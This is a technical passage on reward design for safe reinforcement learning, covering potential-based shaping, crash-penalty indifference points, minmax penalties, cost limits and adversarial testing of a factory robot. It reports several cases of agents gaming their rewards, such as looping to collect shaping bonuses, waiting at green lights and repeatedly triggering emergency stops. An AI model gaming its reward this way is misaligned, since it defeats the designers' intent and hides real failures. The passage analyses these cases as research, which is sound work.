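Many learners keep a table of *Q-values*, estimates of the expected return from taking a given action in a given state. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared two such learners. One starts with every Q-value at zero and receives potential-based shaping, while the other receives no shaping but starts with the Q-value of every action in state s set to Φ(s).

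Suppose both learners take the same first step from s to s′ and receive the true reward r. The first learner has an estimate of zero and a target of r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), because its reward includes the shaping. The second has an estimate of Φ(s) and a target of r + γΦ(s′). The gap between estimate and target is the same for both, so both adjust by the same amount. Wiewiora proved by induction that this holds as long as they have the same experiences. Their estimates for a state always differ by Φ(s) for every action, so any method that chooses actions by the differences between estimates behaves identically in both learners.

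For a fixed metric, potential-based shaping has the same effect as building the designer's knowledge into the initial value estimates, which is Sutton and Barto's alternative. The caution it gives fades in the same way when collisions are rare. Shaping can speed up early learning, but it cannot make up for the lack of evidence about rare harm.

Potential-based shaping is exactly equivalent to changing the agent's initial value estimates when those values are stored in a table, but the equivalence is only a guide for neural networks. Devlin and Kudenko showed that it also fails for potentials that change over time, because initial estimates cannot include later changes to the potential. These changes can therefore keep influencing what the agent explores.

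If shaping acts as a first guess at the value of each state, the overall level of the potential matters as well as the differences between states. In *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Müller and Kudenko (2025) gave an agent on a 25-by-25 grid the best possible potential, the true optimal value of every state. The agent converged quickly when its initial estimates were 0 or 0.01, but failed to converge within 100,000 training steps when they were −1 or 1. They suggest correcting such mismatches between the potential and the initial estimates by adding a constant to the potential of every non-final state, which preserves the designer's preferences among those states.

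Müller and Kudenko also found that continuous potentials always reward some steps wrongly. When the potential is negative, as it is when set to minus the risk, the agent gets a small reward for small moves in the wrong direction. At a risk of 5 and γ of 0.99, the robot gets 0.05 for each step it stands still, and about 0.01 for a step that raises the risk to 5.04. These rewards cancel over a whole episode, but early in training the agent learns mostly from individual steps.

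### Paying the agent to step into lava

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured how this can affect safety during training. Their agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid through the only gap in a line of lava, seeing just a small patch of its surroundings. Reaching the goal gave a reward of up to 1, with less for slower trips, and stepping into lava ended the episode with a reward of 0. They trained the agent with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, in ten runs of 3 million steps for each type of shaping.

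The potential was minus the distance to the goal, scaled to −1 at the start and set to zero at the end of an episode, as the theorem requires. Halfway along, the straight-line version of this potential is −0.5. If the agent steps into lava there, the episode ends, the potential jumps to zero, and the agent receives a shaping reward of 0.5, compared with at most about 0.12 for a step towards the goal.

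Reaching the goal is still better than dying in lava, because both bring the same total shaping reward over an episode and the true reward favours the goal. But a barely trained agent gets its largest single reward for dying. Wiewiora's equivalence also shows the problem, since the matching initial estimates are below zero for every state in which the agent is alive and exactly zero for death.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar predicted that shaping would increase deaths early in training, and it did. These are the results for a 7-by-7 view, where early deaths means the share of episodes in the first 500,000 steps that ended in lava:

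| Shaping | Average success over training | Final success | Early deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 76% | 22.5% |
| Straight-line distance | 0.45 | 61% | 53.3% |
| Straight-line distance, lower next to lava | 0.47 | 64% | 56.3% |
| Shortest path around the lava | 0.84 | 93% | 28.9% |
| One-sided bonus for getting closer | 0.00 | 0% | 7.7% |

With a 5-by-5 view, early deaths rose from 18.7% without shaping to 58.2% with the straight-line potential and 43.0% with the shortest-path one. The added reward for dying can't fully explain this, because the shortest-path potential gives a similar reward but raised early deaths only slightly with the larger view. The straight-line potential also rewards the agent for walking directly at the lava, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

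The shortest-path potential helped the agent learn. Its advantage over no shaping was much clearer with the smaller view than with the larger one, where it was only just statistically significant. The straight-line potential gave no detectable benefit in the lava task. A designer who looked only at final success would therefore choose the shortest-path potential. That would be the right choice if all the training took place in simulation, but on a real factory floor the additional deaths early in training would be injuries.

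Runs with the one-sided bonus had by far the fewest early deaths, but none of the 20 runs, ten with lava and ten with an ordinary wall, learned the task. The agents went back and forth collecting the bonus. Repeating one of these loops is worth up to about 2.0 after discounting, whereas reaching the goal earns a true reward of at most 1.

### Possible remedies

The third row of the table is the closest to a risk signal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar lowered the potential by about 0.12 in cells next to lava, as a designer would to discourage the agent from going there, but early deaths did not fall. This may be because, under the formula, a lower potential beside the lava makes the final jump to zero bigger, so the step into lava now earns about 0.62 instead of 0.5. The lower potential also discourages the agent from using the gap, which is the only way through, because the gap is in the same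 line as the lava. A factory robot would have the same problem if its potential were minus the risk metric, because the metric is usually highest just before a collision.

Adding 1 to the potential of every state except the final ones turns the shaping reward for entering a final state into a penalty. Halfway along, the penalty for stepping into lava would be 0.5. The penalty for stepping into the goal would be about 0.92, which nearly cancels the reward for getting there. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tested this change only in the version with a wall, so whether it would reduce deaths in lava is unknown.

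A simpler remedy is to penalise the harm itself. The lava in this experiment carried no penalty, and a penalty of 1 for dying would have outweighed the reward of 0.5. For the factory robot, the collision penalty should be well above the highest value the risk metric can reach. With a metric capped at 10 and a penalty of 100, a collision still reduces the robot's reward by at least 90. This only makes the net reward for harm negative. It doesn't make training safe, since an untrained robot still has to hit things before it learns to avoid them.

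The wall version also shows that training can fail with no danger nearby. With the smaller view, every run without shaping learned the task, but 3 of the 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned it. In the failed runs, episodes that ran out of time collected more undiscounted reward than successful ones (roughly 2.5 to 2.8, compared with 2.1), because the negative potential adds a small reward for each step spent far from the goal. Khabibullaev and Dandekar don't know why the runs failed. The added reward doesn't seem to explain it, since 2 of 10 runs still failed after they used the shift to turn it into a penalty.

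The theorem compares the returns of policies but doesn't guarantee that an algorithm will find a good one. PPO works with sums of rewards over stretches shorter than a whole episode, and in these experiments the software also rescaled the rewards. Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019), in *Keeping Your Distance*, had already found that a plain distance-to-goal reward can leave learning stuck in local optima, policies that no small change improves. Two small grids and one set of training settings are too few to show how often this happens in practice, but they are enough to justify comparing each shaped robot with an unshaped one and counting collisions throughout training as well as at the end.

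### When the true reward allows too much danger

Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, propose a less restrictive way to keep the best policy unchanged. They start with any shaping reward and correct it using the agent's own estimates. They trim any bonus that would make the agent prefer an action that looks worse than the best one on the true reward, and offset any penalty that would make it avoid the action that looks best. Unlike potential-based shaping, this lets the total shaping reward depend on what the agent does.

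They tested the method on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game with very rare rewards, using a bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. Their corrected bonus did better than the plain one, but earlier corrections that preserve the best policy did not. One of those corrections subtracts all the accumulated bonuses at the end of the episode, and another fades the bonuses out during training.

The correction would be less helpful with a risk penalty. Suppose the robot's fastest route passes close to a worker, but the robot has never had a collision there. The robot estimates that this route is best, so the correction would offset the penalty for closeness until the robot preferred the route again. This would remove the caution where the robot lacks evidence of harm. The proof for the ideal version uses the true values of actions, which a robot that has never seen a collision doesn't have.

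New claims that a method preserves the best policy also deserve some suspicion. Forbes and colleagues describe a 2015 method that converted arbitrary rewards into potentials that depend on the state, the action and the time. In 2022, other researchers showed that this conversion can change the best policy after all.

Potential-based shaping leaves any flaws in the true reward in place, even when its guarantee holds exactly. If the penalty for collisions is too small, a reckless robot that makes a few extra deliveries earns a higher expected return than a careful one. Shaping adds the same constant to both returns, so the reckless robot still has the higher return, however accurate the risk metric is. A designer who prefers the careful robot has to raise the collision penalty, or penalise danger directly and accept that this changes which policy is best.

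## Setting the price of harm against progress

If a reckless robot earns a higher return than a careful one, the collision penalty is too small, but it is hard to judge whether a penalty such as −95 is large enough. People find it easier to say what crash rate they would accept from a vehicle. In 2021, Knox and colleagues published a test that converts a reward function into the crash rate at which driving earns the same return as staying parked.

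### From a penalty to a crash rate

The test compares three trips. In the first, the vehicle arrives. In the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway. In the third, it never leaves its parking place. Most people would rank arriving above parking, and parking above crashing. If the returns have the same order, there is some probability of arriving, p, at which driving and parking are worth the same:

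return for parking = p × return for arriving + (1 − p) × return for crashing.

This is the *indifference point*. Suppose arriving earns 10, parking earns 0, crashing halfway earns −95, and the trip is 10 km long. If p is the probability of arriving, driving and parking earn the same on average when 10p − 95(1 − p) = 0. This gives p = 95/105, or 9.5 arrivals for every crash. The arrivals cover 95 km and the crashed trip covers 5 km, so the indifference point is one crash per 100 km. A car that crashes every 110 km would earn more on average than a parked one. To move the indifference point to one crash per million kilometres, the designer would have to set the reward for crashing to about −1,000,000.

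Ranking the three trips correctly is therefore not enough. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give an example with returns of 10, 0 and −50. The order is correct, but a car that crashes on one trip in ten averages 4, which is higher than the parked car's 0.

The same figures also determine which of two driving policies scores higher. With a crash scored at −95, a faster policy scores higher than a slower one if it gains eleven extra arrivals for every arrival it turns into a crash.

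### What published rewards allowed

Knox and colleagues applied the test to the driving literature of 2017 to 2020. Of their 19 publications, 13 used shaping, as noted earlier. They studied ten in detail, mostly by writing to the authors for missing information, and could calculate the returns for nine. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher return for crashing halfway than for staying parked. These are four of the nine:

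| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrival | Indifference point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator, 2017 | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none |
| Racing game, 2018 | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | none |
| Crossing a junction with a clear view, 2018 | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | one crash per 0.11 km |
| Driving through a crowd, 2019 | about −2,342 | −120 | −31.4 | one crash per 1.02 km |

(For the crowd task, the survey's appendix prints −515.71 for the crash. The reward formula gives about −2,342, which is also the value that matches the published indifference point.)

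Knox and colleagues describe the CARLA reward as adding 1 for each metre of progress and subtracting 0.00002 for a crash that completely wrecked the car. The car could make up for that penalty by driving 0.02 millimetres. The penalty for leaving the lane was 2, which is 100,000 times the penalty for wrecking the car.

The crowd reward was the strictest of the nine, yet even it would favour driving over parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues roughly estimated the drunk teenagers' crash rate by taking the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group and multiplying it by 37 to account for drunkenness. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the rewards because a simulator counts minor collisions that are never reported to police, but it would have to be off by a factor of about 2,000 to change the conclusion.

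Knox and colleagues add that nobody should judge the racing game by real-world safety standards. Without it, six of the other eight rewards still scored a crash above parking. The calculations depend on assumed speeds and route lengths, and they ignore discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Discounting would not reverse the result for the seven rewards, because the crash penalty comes after the rewards for driving and so is discounted more.

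### Eight checks, and how designers choose the number

The comparison of trips and the indifference point are two of eight checks that Knox and colleagues recommend for any reward function:

1. Does it reward hints about how to behave, without a method such as potential-based shaping that keeps the best policy unchanged?
2. Does it rank any two trips differently from the way people would?
3. Does its indifference point allow more harm than people would accept?
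4. Has the trained agent picked up a bad habit that earns it extra reward?
5. Does it leave out an outcome that matters, such as the passengers' comfort?
6. Does it count one outcome twice, as when a collision penalty and a repair bill both cover the same dent?
7. Did the designer tune it by watching what an agent learned from it?
8. Does the published description omit the reward, the discount factor, the length of a time step or the conditions that end an episode?

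A bad result on any of the first four reveals a fault in the reward. On the last four it is only a warning.

Nearly everybody fails the seventh check, which looks for trial-and-error reward design. All eight research groups that described their reward design to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, and Knox reports the same of 92% of 24 reinforcement learning experts. In a study described in the slides, experts wrote rewards for a small game in which an agent has to find food and water. One expert tried a reward that led to a score of 138,092 with one learning algorithm, then submitted a different reward that led to a score of 1,031 with the same algorithm. Just over half of the experts submitted rewards whose best policies did badly when the food and water were further apart.

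Most of the experts (83%) had ranked the situations by desirability and given the better ones more reward, without working out the total reward over an episode. A collision penalty is easy to get wrong this way. With a reward of 1 per metre, a robot offsets a penalty of −100 by travelling 100 metres, so the penalty is less severe than it looks.

Training software can also change the size of a penalty relative to the rewards without the designer noticing. Knox warns in a set of slides about clipping, which limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, a collision penalty of 1,000,000 becomes 1, the same size as a reward of 1 for arriving.

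Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the weights have a meaning outside the program. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people will pay to reduce small risks. At that value, a factory that makes $2 on each delivery would set the penalty for a death equal to the reward for 5.8 million deliveries. Workers who bear the risk while the factory keeps the $2 might reasonably want a higher penalty, and it would be easier to argue about an amount in dollars than about a bare weight such as −95.

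### The robot that won't leave the depot

A realistic crash penalty can teach a robot not to move. Suppose the reward is 10 for arriving, 0 for parking and −95 for crashing, and a half-trained robot crashes on one trip in ten. Driving then averages −0.5 per trip, so the robot does better to stay parked, but then it never gets the practice that would make it safer. With a crash penalty of 1,000,000, driving is better than parking only if the robot crashes on fewer than one trip in 100,000.

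In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) discuss an earlier driving planner whose reward only penalized collisions and leaving the road. In traffic that reacts to the car, the best policy under that reward would be never to move. They explain that the planner learned to drive because its designers also trained it to imitate recorded driving, and because its simulator replayed recorded traffic, which would hit a stationary car.

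Knox and colleagues reply that a lenient penalty doesn't solve the problem, because a penalty small enough for a beginner is too small for an expert. They propose starting from a policy that already drives fairly well. Alternatively, they suggest setting the true penalty first, then training with a much smaller one and raising it to the true value as the robot improves. The temporary reduction in the crash penalty then counts as shaping.

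They did not test the second remedy. Its penalty reaches full size just when collisions have become rare, so most batches of experience contain no collisions and the occasional one contains an enormous penalty. This is a drawback even in simulation, where the remedy looks sensible because early crashes hurt nobody. Imitation at least starts the robot closer to safe driving, if someone can supply good demonstrations.

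### How large a penalty guarantees safety

An indifference point only determines when driving is better than parking. A designer may instead want the best policy to avoid harm altogether. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) worked out how large a penalty this requires when actions have no random effects, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*.

The engineer first lists the *unsafe* states, such as touching a worker. Some other states are *irrecoverable*, meaning that the robot will end up in an unsafe state whatever it does. For example, it may not have hit anyone yet but be going too fast to stop. Thomas and colleagues assume that an agent in an irrecoverable state always reaches an unsafe one within H steps. In their model, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a penalty of C at every step.

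Suppose ordinary rewards lie between r_min and r_max per step. At best, an agent that takes an unsafe action collects r_max for H steps and then pays C for ever. With discounting, the total is

[r_max(1 − γ^H) − Cγ^H] / (1 − γ).

An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe from then on, so at worst it collects r_min for ever, which comes to r_min / (1 − γ). The safe action is certain to be better if this worst case exceeds the best case for the unsafe action. Rearranging gives their Lemma 3.1:

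C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H − r_max.

Paying C for ever has the same effect as a single penalty of C / (1 − γ), which is what most designers would put in a reward. With rewards between 0 and 1, the minimum penalties are:

| Discount factor γ | H | C, paid every step | Equivalent single penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 steps | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 1.73 | 173 |
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 1.87 | 18.7 |
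| 0.9 | 100 steps | 37,648 | about 376,000 |

The first row uses the discount factor and look-ahead from Thomas and colleagues' experiments. A penalty of 10.6 is enough there because once a collision is unavoidable, the robot has only ten steps left to collect reward. In the last row, the collision is 100 steps away and its penalty is discounted to almost nothing, so the penalty has to be huge to affect the robot's behavior. For a heavy, slow-braking robot, raising γ may therefore work better than raising the penalty.

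Thomas and colleagues built an algorithm on this result. It learns to predict the effects of its actions, then practises on short imagined sequences, where it can encounter many of the disasters. It also recalculates C from the rewards observed so far. They tested it on four simulated walking and hopping robots, where a safety violation meant falling over or, for one robot, touching the ground with its head. They reported that it performed about as well as several existing safe-learning methods, with far fewer violations. Their guarantee for learned predictions assumes that the algorithm uses the worst predicted outcome, but they trained on the average because using the worst seemed to make the robots too cautious.

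The penalties in the table can be small only because the outcomes involve no chance. Suppose a shortcut carries a one-in-1,000 chance of hitting a worker. A penalty of 10.6 lowers the shortcut's expected return by about 0.01, and the possible loss of future reward lowers it by at most another 0.1. If the shortcut saves more than these two amounts combined, the best policy takes it.

### Allowing for chance

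Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derived a penalty for environments with random effects. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible, since no policy may be able to bring it to zero. Their *minmax penalty* is

(r_max − r_min) × D / K,

or the size of the worst ordinary penalty, if that is larger. D, the *diameter*, is the longest average time that an episode can take, over all starting points and all policies that are certain to finish. K, the *controllability*, measures how much the choice of policy affects safety. It is the smallest difference that switching between two policies can make to the probability of finishing safely, measured from the starting point where the difference is greatest. (This has to mean the smallest difference above zero. Otherwise two equally safe routes would make K zero and the penalty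 infinite.)

The reasoning resembles Thomas and colleagues'. A less safe policy can gain at most about (r_max − r_min) × D in ordinary reward, and it raises the probability of harm by at least K from some starting point. The penalty multiplied by K therefore has to exceed this maximum gain.

A small example in the paper shows why entering an unsafe state needs a penalty. Each step has a penalty of 1, the goal is two steps away, and an unsafe state is one step away. The best policy is to enter the unsafe state, because the step penalties then stop sooner. The agent goes to the goal only if the penalty for entering the unsafe state is more than 2.

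Nangue Tasse and colleagues proved that any penalty above the minmax value makes the best policy safe, whatever the other rewards are. They also state that any smaller penalty makes it unsafe, which is wrong in general because a much smaller penalty is often enough. If the reward for reaching the goal in the example were 100, the agent would go there even if the penalty for the unsafe state were only 1, although the formula gives a penalty of 202.

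For the factory robot, the penalty would be enormous. A five-minute delivery at ten decisions a second takes 3,000 steps. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and switching from a careful policy to a slightly less careful one raises the collision probability by one in 100,000, the formula gives a penalty of 300 million. A single collision would outweigh everything else the robot had learned from that batch.

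Nobody could calculate D and K for a real factory, because this would mean examining every policy. The practical algorithm, which the proof doesn't cover, replaces them with a running estimate: the gap between the highest and lowest values the agent has so far assigned to any state. It penalizes the agent by this amount whenever the agent enters an unsafe state. This effectively sets K to 1, which Nangue Tasse and colleagues justify for environments without chance. Where chance plays a part, they expect accidents to lower the value estimates and so raise the penalty over time.

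They first tested the learned penalty on a grid with one lava cell, where a quarter of the agent's moves were replaced by random ones. Fixed penalties near 0 led to policies that often ended in the lava, and fixed penalties near 5 slowed learning. The learned penalty balanced safety and learning speed well, and it grew when they made the moves more random.

The method applies only when harm ends the episode, and it treats all harms as equally bad. Nangue Tasse and colleagues point out that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. They suggest scaling the penalty down for lesser harms, but that would mean choosing weights by hand again.

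### Setting a limit instead of a price

A designer who can't decide what a collision costs may still be able to say how many are acceptable. *Constrained* reinforcement learning uses two signals, a reward to maximise and a cost whose expected total must stay below a limit. A common way to enforce the limit is to train on

reward − λ × cost,

where λ (lambda), the *multiplier*, is a price that the algorithm adjusts as it goes. After each round of training, it changes λ by a small amount proportional to the measured cost minus the limit. The price rises while the robot breaks the limit and falls when it has room to spare, but never goes below zero.

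Setting a limit means the designer doesn't have to guess how heavily to penalize harm, and the limit has units that people can discuss. But it applies only to whatever the designer has chosen as the cost. If the cost is actual collisions, most rounds of training won't contain any, so the multiplier drifts down in most rounds and jumps in the rest. This is a strong reason to use a risk metric as the cost, but the limit then applies to the metric rather than to collisions.

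Suppose the cost is the number of seconds per delivery that the robot spends within two metres of a worker, with a limit of 5. The robot again has a choice between the crowded aisle and the fast back route past a blind corner:

| Route | Reward | Seconds near workers | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowded aisle | 10 | 20 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Back route | 9 | 1 | 1 in 50,000 |

At first λ is zero and the robot uses the aisle, exceeding the limit by 15 seconds. If the algorithm adds 0.001 for each second over the limit, λ rises by 0.015 a round. Once λ passes 1/19 (about 0.053), the back route scores higher and the robot switches to it. The robot is now 4 seconds under the limit, so λ falls until the robot switches back, and it keeps alternating between the two routes. Over many rounds the average settles at about 5 seconds, as the designer asked. The robot takes the back route on roughly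 four deliveries in five and has about 16 times as many collisions as before the algorithm enforced the limit.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues object that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward, and that designers usually set the cost limit too high. In 2023 they compared their method with two constrained algorithms on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without touching hazards. One used a multiplier, and the other tried to keep each policy update within the limit. They set the limit to zero, the best value they found for both. With that limit, the multiplier can never fall, because the cost is never below zero.

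Even so, both constrained algorithms learned risky policies that collected reward quickly and often ended in a collision. The minmax version failed much less often but earned less reward. These results show that setting the cost limit to zero doesn't guarantee zero cost. The comparison covers only one navigation task with ten runs per method, so it doesn't establish that penalties beat limits in general. A limit on expected cost also ignores how the cost is spread across deliveries, a problem that tail-risk limits are designed to address.

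### Simple and shaped rewards at large scale

Another way to make reward terms easier to balance is to use fewer of them. Jaeger and colleagues tested this in CARLA with two reward designs. The shaped design, from an earlier planner called Roach, adds up rewards for matching the speed, position and heading that hand-written rules recommend. Their own design rewards the percentage of the route completed, up to 100 in total. A collision ends the episode and subtracts 1 from the reward. Lesser faults, such as speeding, multiply the reward for progress by a factor between 0 and 1.

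They measured performance with CARLA's driving score, which multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. The result depended on the *mini-batch size*, which is the number of recorded steps that the algorithm averages over in each update. These are the averages over five training runs, with the standard deviation between runs:

| Reward | Mini-batch of 256 | Mini-batch of 1,024 |
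|---|---|---|
| Shaped (Roach) | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
| Route completion | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

The shaped reward did better with small batches, as its defenders would expect. With larger batches, the car trained on it got stuck standing still on many routes, where it still received the full reward for position and heading. Jaeger and colleagues suspect that averaging over more steps removes noise that would otherwise help the learner escape such behavior.

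The shaped reward had another loophole. A car earned the full speed reward for standing at a red light, and red lights in CARLA last much longer than green ones. Some cars learned to wait at a green light until it turned red again. Most eventually stopped doing this, but they still slowed down as they approached a green light.

The best scores for the two rewards in the table are 38 and 34, a difference within the variation between runs. The case for the simple reward is that it works with large batches, which are needed to train on far more data. With 300 million steps of experience and batches of 16,384, its score rose to 64. The original Roach planner scored 22, and a planner that follows hand-written rules scored 73. Compared with Roach, the rate of collisions with pedestrians fell from 0.45 to 0.01 and with vehicles from 2.42 to 0.36. Roach had only 10 million steps, so much of that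 improvement may come from scale. The experiment also doesn't show what a better shaped reward could do with the same data.

GIGAFLOW, a 2025 system, scaled up with a weighted mix of reward terms. It varied the weights at random while training a single network to drive under all of them, so the weights could be chosen afterwards. Jaeger and colleagues report that it scored 93.8 on nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic, compared with 93.1 for their best model. GIGAFLOW used about 1,000 times as many training steps, but its simulator was so fast that the total compute was similar.

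The simple reward also fails the first comparison in Knox and colleagues' test. A car that crashes halfway earns 50 for progress and loses 1 for the collision, for a total of 49, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the collision penalty small so that an untrained car wouldn't score worse by driving than by staying parked. The trained car avoided most collisions because a crash also loses it the reward for the rest of the route. A crash halfway along loses 51 in total, but a crash after 99% of the route loses only 2. Hitting a person near the destination therefore reduces the reward far less than hitting one at the start, although the injury may be just as bad, so this reward doesn't measure harm. It also gives the car no reason to refuse a trip in fog, however likely a crash is.

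For nuPlan, Jaeger and colleagues had to add a bonus for every moment without a crash, because cars trained only on progress drove aggressively. With the bonus, a completed trip earns 100, a parked car 60, and a crash halfway through the time and the route about 49.6. This ranks the three outcomes correctly, but a car that crashes this way on about four trips in five and completes the rest still earns as much on average as a parked car.

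*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) takes the opposite view. It attributes much of the trouble in the field to sparse and poorly shaped rewards, and recommends better-shaped ones that take safety into account. The small-batch result supports this for anyone without the computing power to train at scale. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (2025) combines the two approaches. A teacher learns from a detailed reward that includes penalties for collisions and for straying from the lane, and a student then trains on a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. In the lane-following task, success means stopping within two metres of the goal without a collision. Crashing and staying parked both earn 0, so that reward alone does not favour staying parked over crashing.

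Even the route-completion reward contains a risk metric. In CARLA, the car earns half the usual reward for progress over the next 500 steps if a one-second forecast at constant speed predicts a collision. Because this factor multiplies progress, a parked car gains nothing from a perfect time to collision. Jaeger and colleagues also tried adding the terms, weighted as in nuPlan's own score: 5 parts progress, 5 time to collision, 4 speed limit and 2 comfort. A parked car can then collect 11 of the 16 parts, and early trials in CARLA went worse for this reason. In nuPlan, where cars start out moving, the change raised the overall score from 90.6 to 93.1 in traffic that reacts to the car, though that model also had twice as much training. The score for time to collision rose from 92.3 to 93.3, while the score for avoiding collisions stayed at 97.1.

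## Rewarding danger to find failures in a system under test

The penalties and limits described so far are meant to keep a robot out of danger. Engineers can also use a risk metric to check whether those measures worked. They leave the robot's controller, the *system under test*, unchanged and train a second program, the testing agent, in simulation. The testing agent controls something in the robot's surroundings, such as a pedestrian, another vehicle or the weather, and earns more reward as the robot's situation becomes more dangerous.

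As in training the robot itself, collisions alone would be too rare to learn from, so the tester also earns reward for getting close to one. A separate *safety specification* defines failures by labeling each simulated state safe or unsafe.

The reward can be crude because a separate check against the specification determines whether the tester has found a failure. A tester that earns a high score without causing a violation hasn't found one. But if the tester finds no failures, the reward may just have led it to search in the wrong places.

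### The worker who kept stopping the robot

Huck and colleagues tested the control software of a real factory robot that delivers car parts. Ceiling cameras track the robot and the worker, and the controller predicts where the worker will go and plans around them. As a backup, laser scanners stop the robot when anything enters a zone around it. The testing agent controlled the worker, choosing a walking speed of up to 1.5 m/s and a turning rate of up to 90 degrees a second. Collisions counted as failures unless the worker walked into a stationary robot or into the back of a moving one, since those collisions don't reveal a flaw in the robot.

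Their risk formula has three cases:

- in a collision, risk = 100 × (1 + worker's speed × robot's speed / product of their maximum speeds);
- if the robot is moving but not touching the worker, risk = e^(−d), where d is the distance between them in metres;
- otherwise, risk = 0.

A collision therefore scores between 100 and 200, and a near miss scores at most 1. Because the heuristic multiplies the robot's speed by the worker's, a robot that hits a motionless worker at full speed scores 100, the same as the gentlest touch. Taken literally, the heuristic also gives 100 when the worker walks into a stationary robot, which the specification doesn't count as a failure. Anyone who reuses it should reserve the large score for collisions that count as failures.

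The worker started by crossing the robot's path, facing it, or walking ahead of it in the same direction. The scanner zone had a radius of 1.25 m or 2 m, or was absent. The researchers chose the worker's actions either at random or with PPO, which they rewarded for the sum of the risk scores or for their maximum. They stopped the random worker from walking into walls because this had made it a very weak opponent. They ran each of the 27 configurations with three random seeds, for a total of 81 runs of up to 20,000 episodes each. An episode ended when the robot reached its goal, when a collision violated the specification, or after 30 simulated seconds.

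With summed risk, the worker often learned to accumulate reward without causing a collision. It walked in front of the robot until the scanner triggered an emergency stop. The worker got no reward while the robot was stationary, so it stepped out of the zone, waited for the robot to start moving, and repeated this. Some simulations stalled completely. The researchers added a rule that ended the episode if the worker stayed in the scanner zone too long without a collision, which reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it.

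### Loitering or colliding

At 1 m from the moving robot, the worker earns e^(−1), or about 0.37, per step. Without discounting, 272 such steps earn as much as a collision that scores 100. At ten steps a second, those steps take about 27 seconds, and an episode can last 30 seconds.

The discount factor γ affects whether the worker does better to collide at once or loiter first. Suppose the worker could cause a collision worth 100 right now. Waiting another step at 1 m earns 0.37 but reduces the value of the collision by 100 × (1 − γ). With γ at 0.99, the reduction is 1, so the worker does better to collide at once. With γ at 0.999, the reduction is only 0.1, so it does better to loiter and collide at the last possible moment. The break-even value of γ is about 0.9963.

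It might seem that a low discount factor solves the problem, but some collisions take time to set up. Suppose that exposing a flaw requires the worker to spend 100 steps out of range, earning nothing, before stepping out from behind a shelf. These are the values at the start:

| Discount factor γ | Stay at 1 m for 300 steps | Collide now | Collide after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 100 | 100 |
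| 0.999 | 95 | 100 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 35 | 100 | 37 |
| 0.9 | 3.7 | 100 | 0.003 |

At γ = 0.9, the worker will cause any collision within reach but has almost no incentive to prepare the ambush. At γ = 0.999, loitering also beats the ambush. At γ = 0.99, the ambush barely wins, and a slightly longer wait would reverse the result.

These figures overstate the value of the emergency-stop trick, because the robot stands still for part of every cycle. With the larger scanner, the robot also starts to brake when the worker is 2 m away, where the reward is only 0.14 per step, so 300 such steps would total about 41, less than the reward for a collision. The worker may have settled on the trick because it found the small rewards long before it managed a collision.

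Potential-based shaping would be one remedy, since repeated trips in and out of the scanner zone would earn nothing overall. Huck and colleagues instead wrote a second version of the reward, in which the worker receives nothing until the last step, when it receives the highest risk score of the episode. Ten near misses that each score 0.4 then earn a total of 0.4, while a collision still earns at least 100.

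They found no reward hacking in the runs with maximum risk. The new reward also did better on most of their other measures:

| | Summed risk | Maximum risk | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons with more collisions than random | 19 of 27 | 24 of 27 | |
| Collision types found with a scanner, over six set-ups | 37 of 54 | 38 of 54 | 35 of 54 |
| Average runtime | 57 hours | 34 hours | |

The 27 comparisons probably cover the nine combinations of starting position and scanner with three random seeds each, because the 27 configurations already include the three ways of choosing actions.

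The runtime fell in all nine combinations, by 19% to 61%. It fell by 19% to 29% even without a scanner, when there were no emergency stops to exploit, so exploiting them can't explain the whole reduction. The worker may also have spent less time lingering near the moving robot.

The results for diversity are much less impressive. The researchers sorted collisions into nine types by criteria such as direction, speed and whether the scanner had triggered. Without a scanner, only eight types were possible, and all three methods found them all. With a scanner, learning found two or three more types than random choice across the six set-ups combined. Learning also found more collisions of each type, so a run is less likely to miss a type altogether. The researchers studied only one robot and don't claim that the findings hold generally.

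### Why a maximum needs a memory

When an agent maximises its highest reward, the best action depends on what it has already received. In an example from *To the Max* (Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt, 2024), an agent receives 6 and then chooses between two gambles. The first pays 12 or 0 with equal chance, and the second pays 9 or 7 with equal chance. The first is better because it leaves the agent with a maximum of 12 or 6, which averages 9, while the second averages 8. Without the earlier 6, the first gamble would average only 6, so the agent should choose the second.

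A policy can't distinguish these two cases unless its state includes the highest reward so far. With discounting, Veviurko and colleagues divide this number by γ at every step to keep it comparable with later rewards. The simulated worker's state needs the same addition. A worker standing 3 m from the robot should act differently after a near miss that scored 0.9 than at the start of an episode, because another approach that can only reach 0.5 wouldn't raise the maximum.

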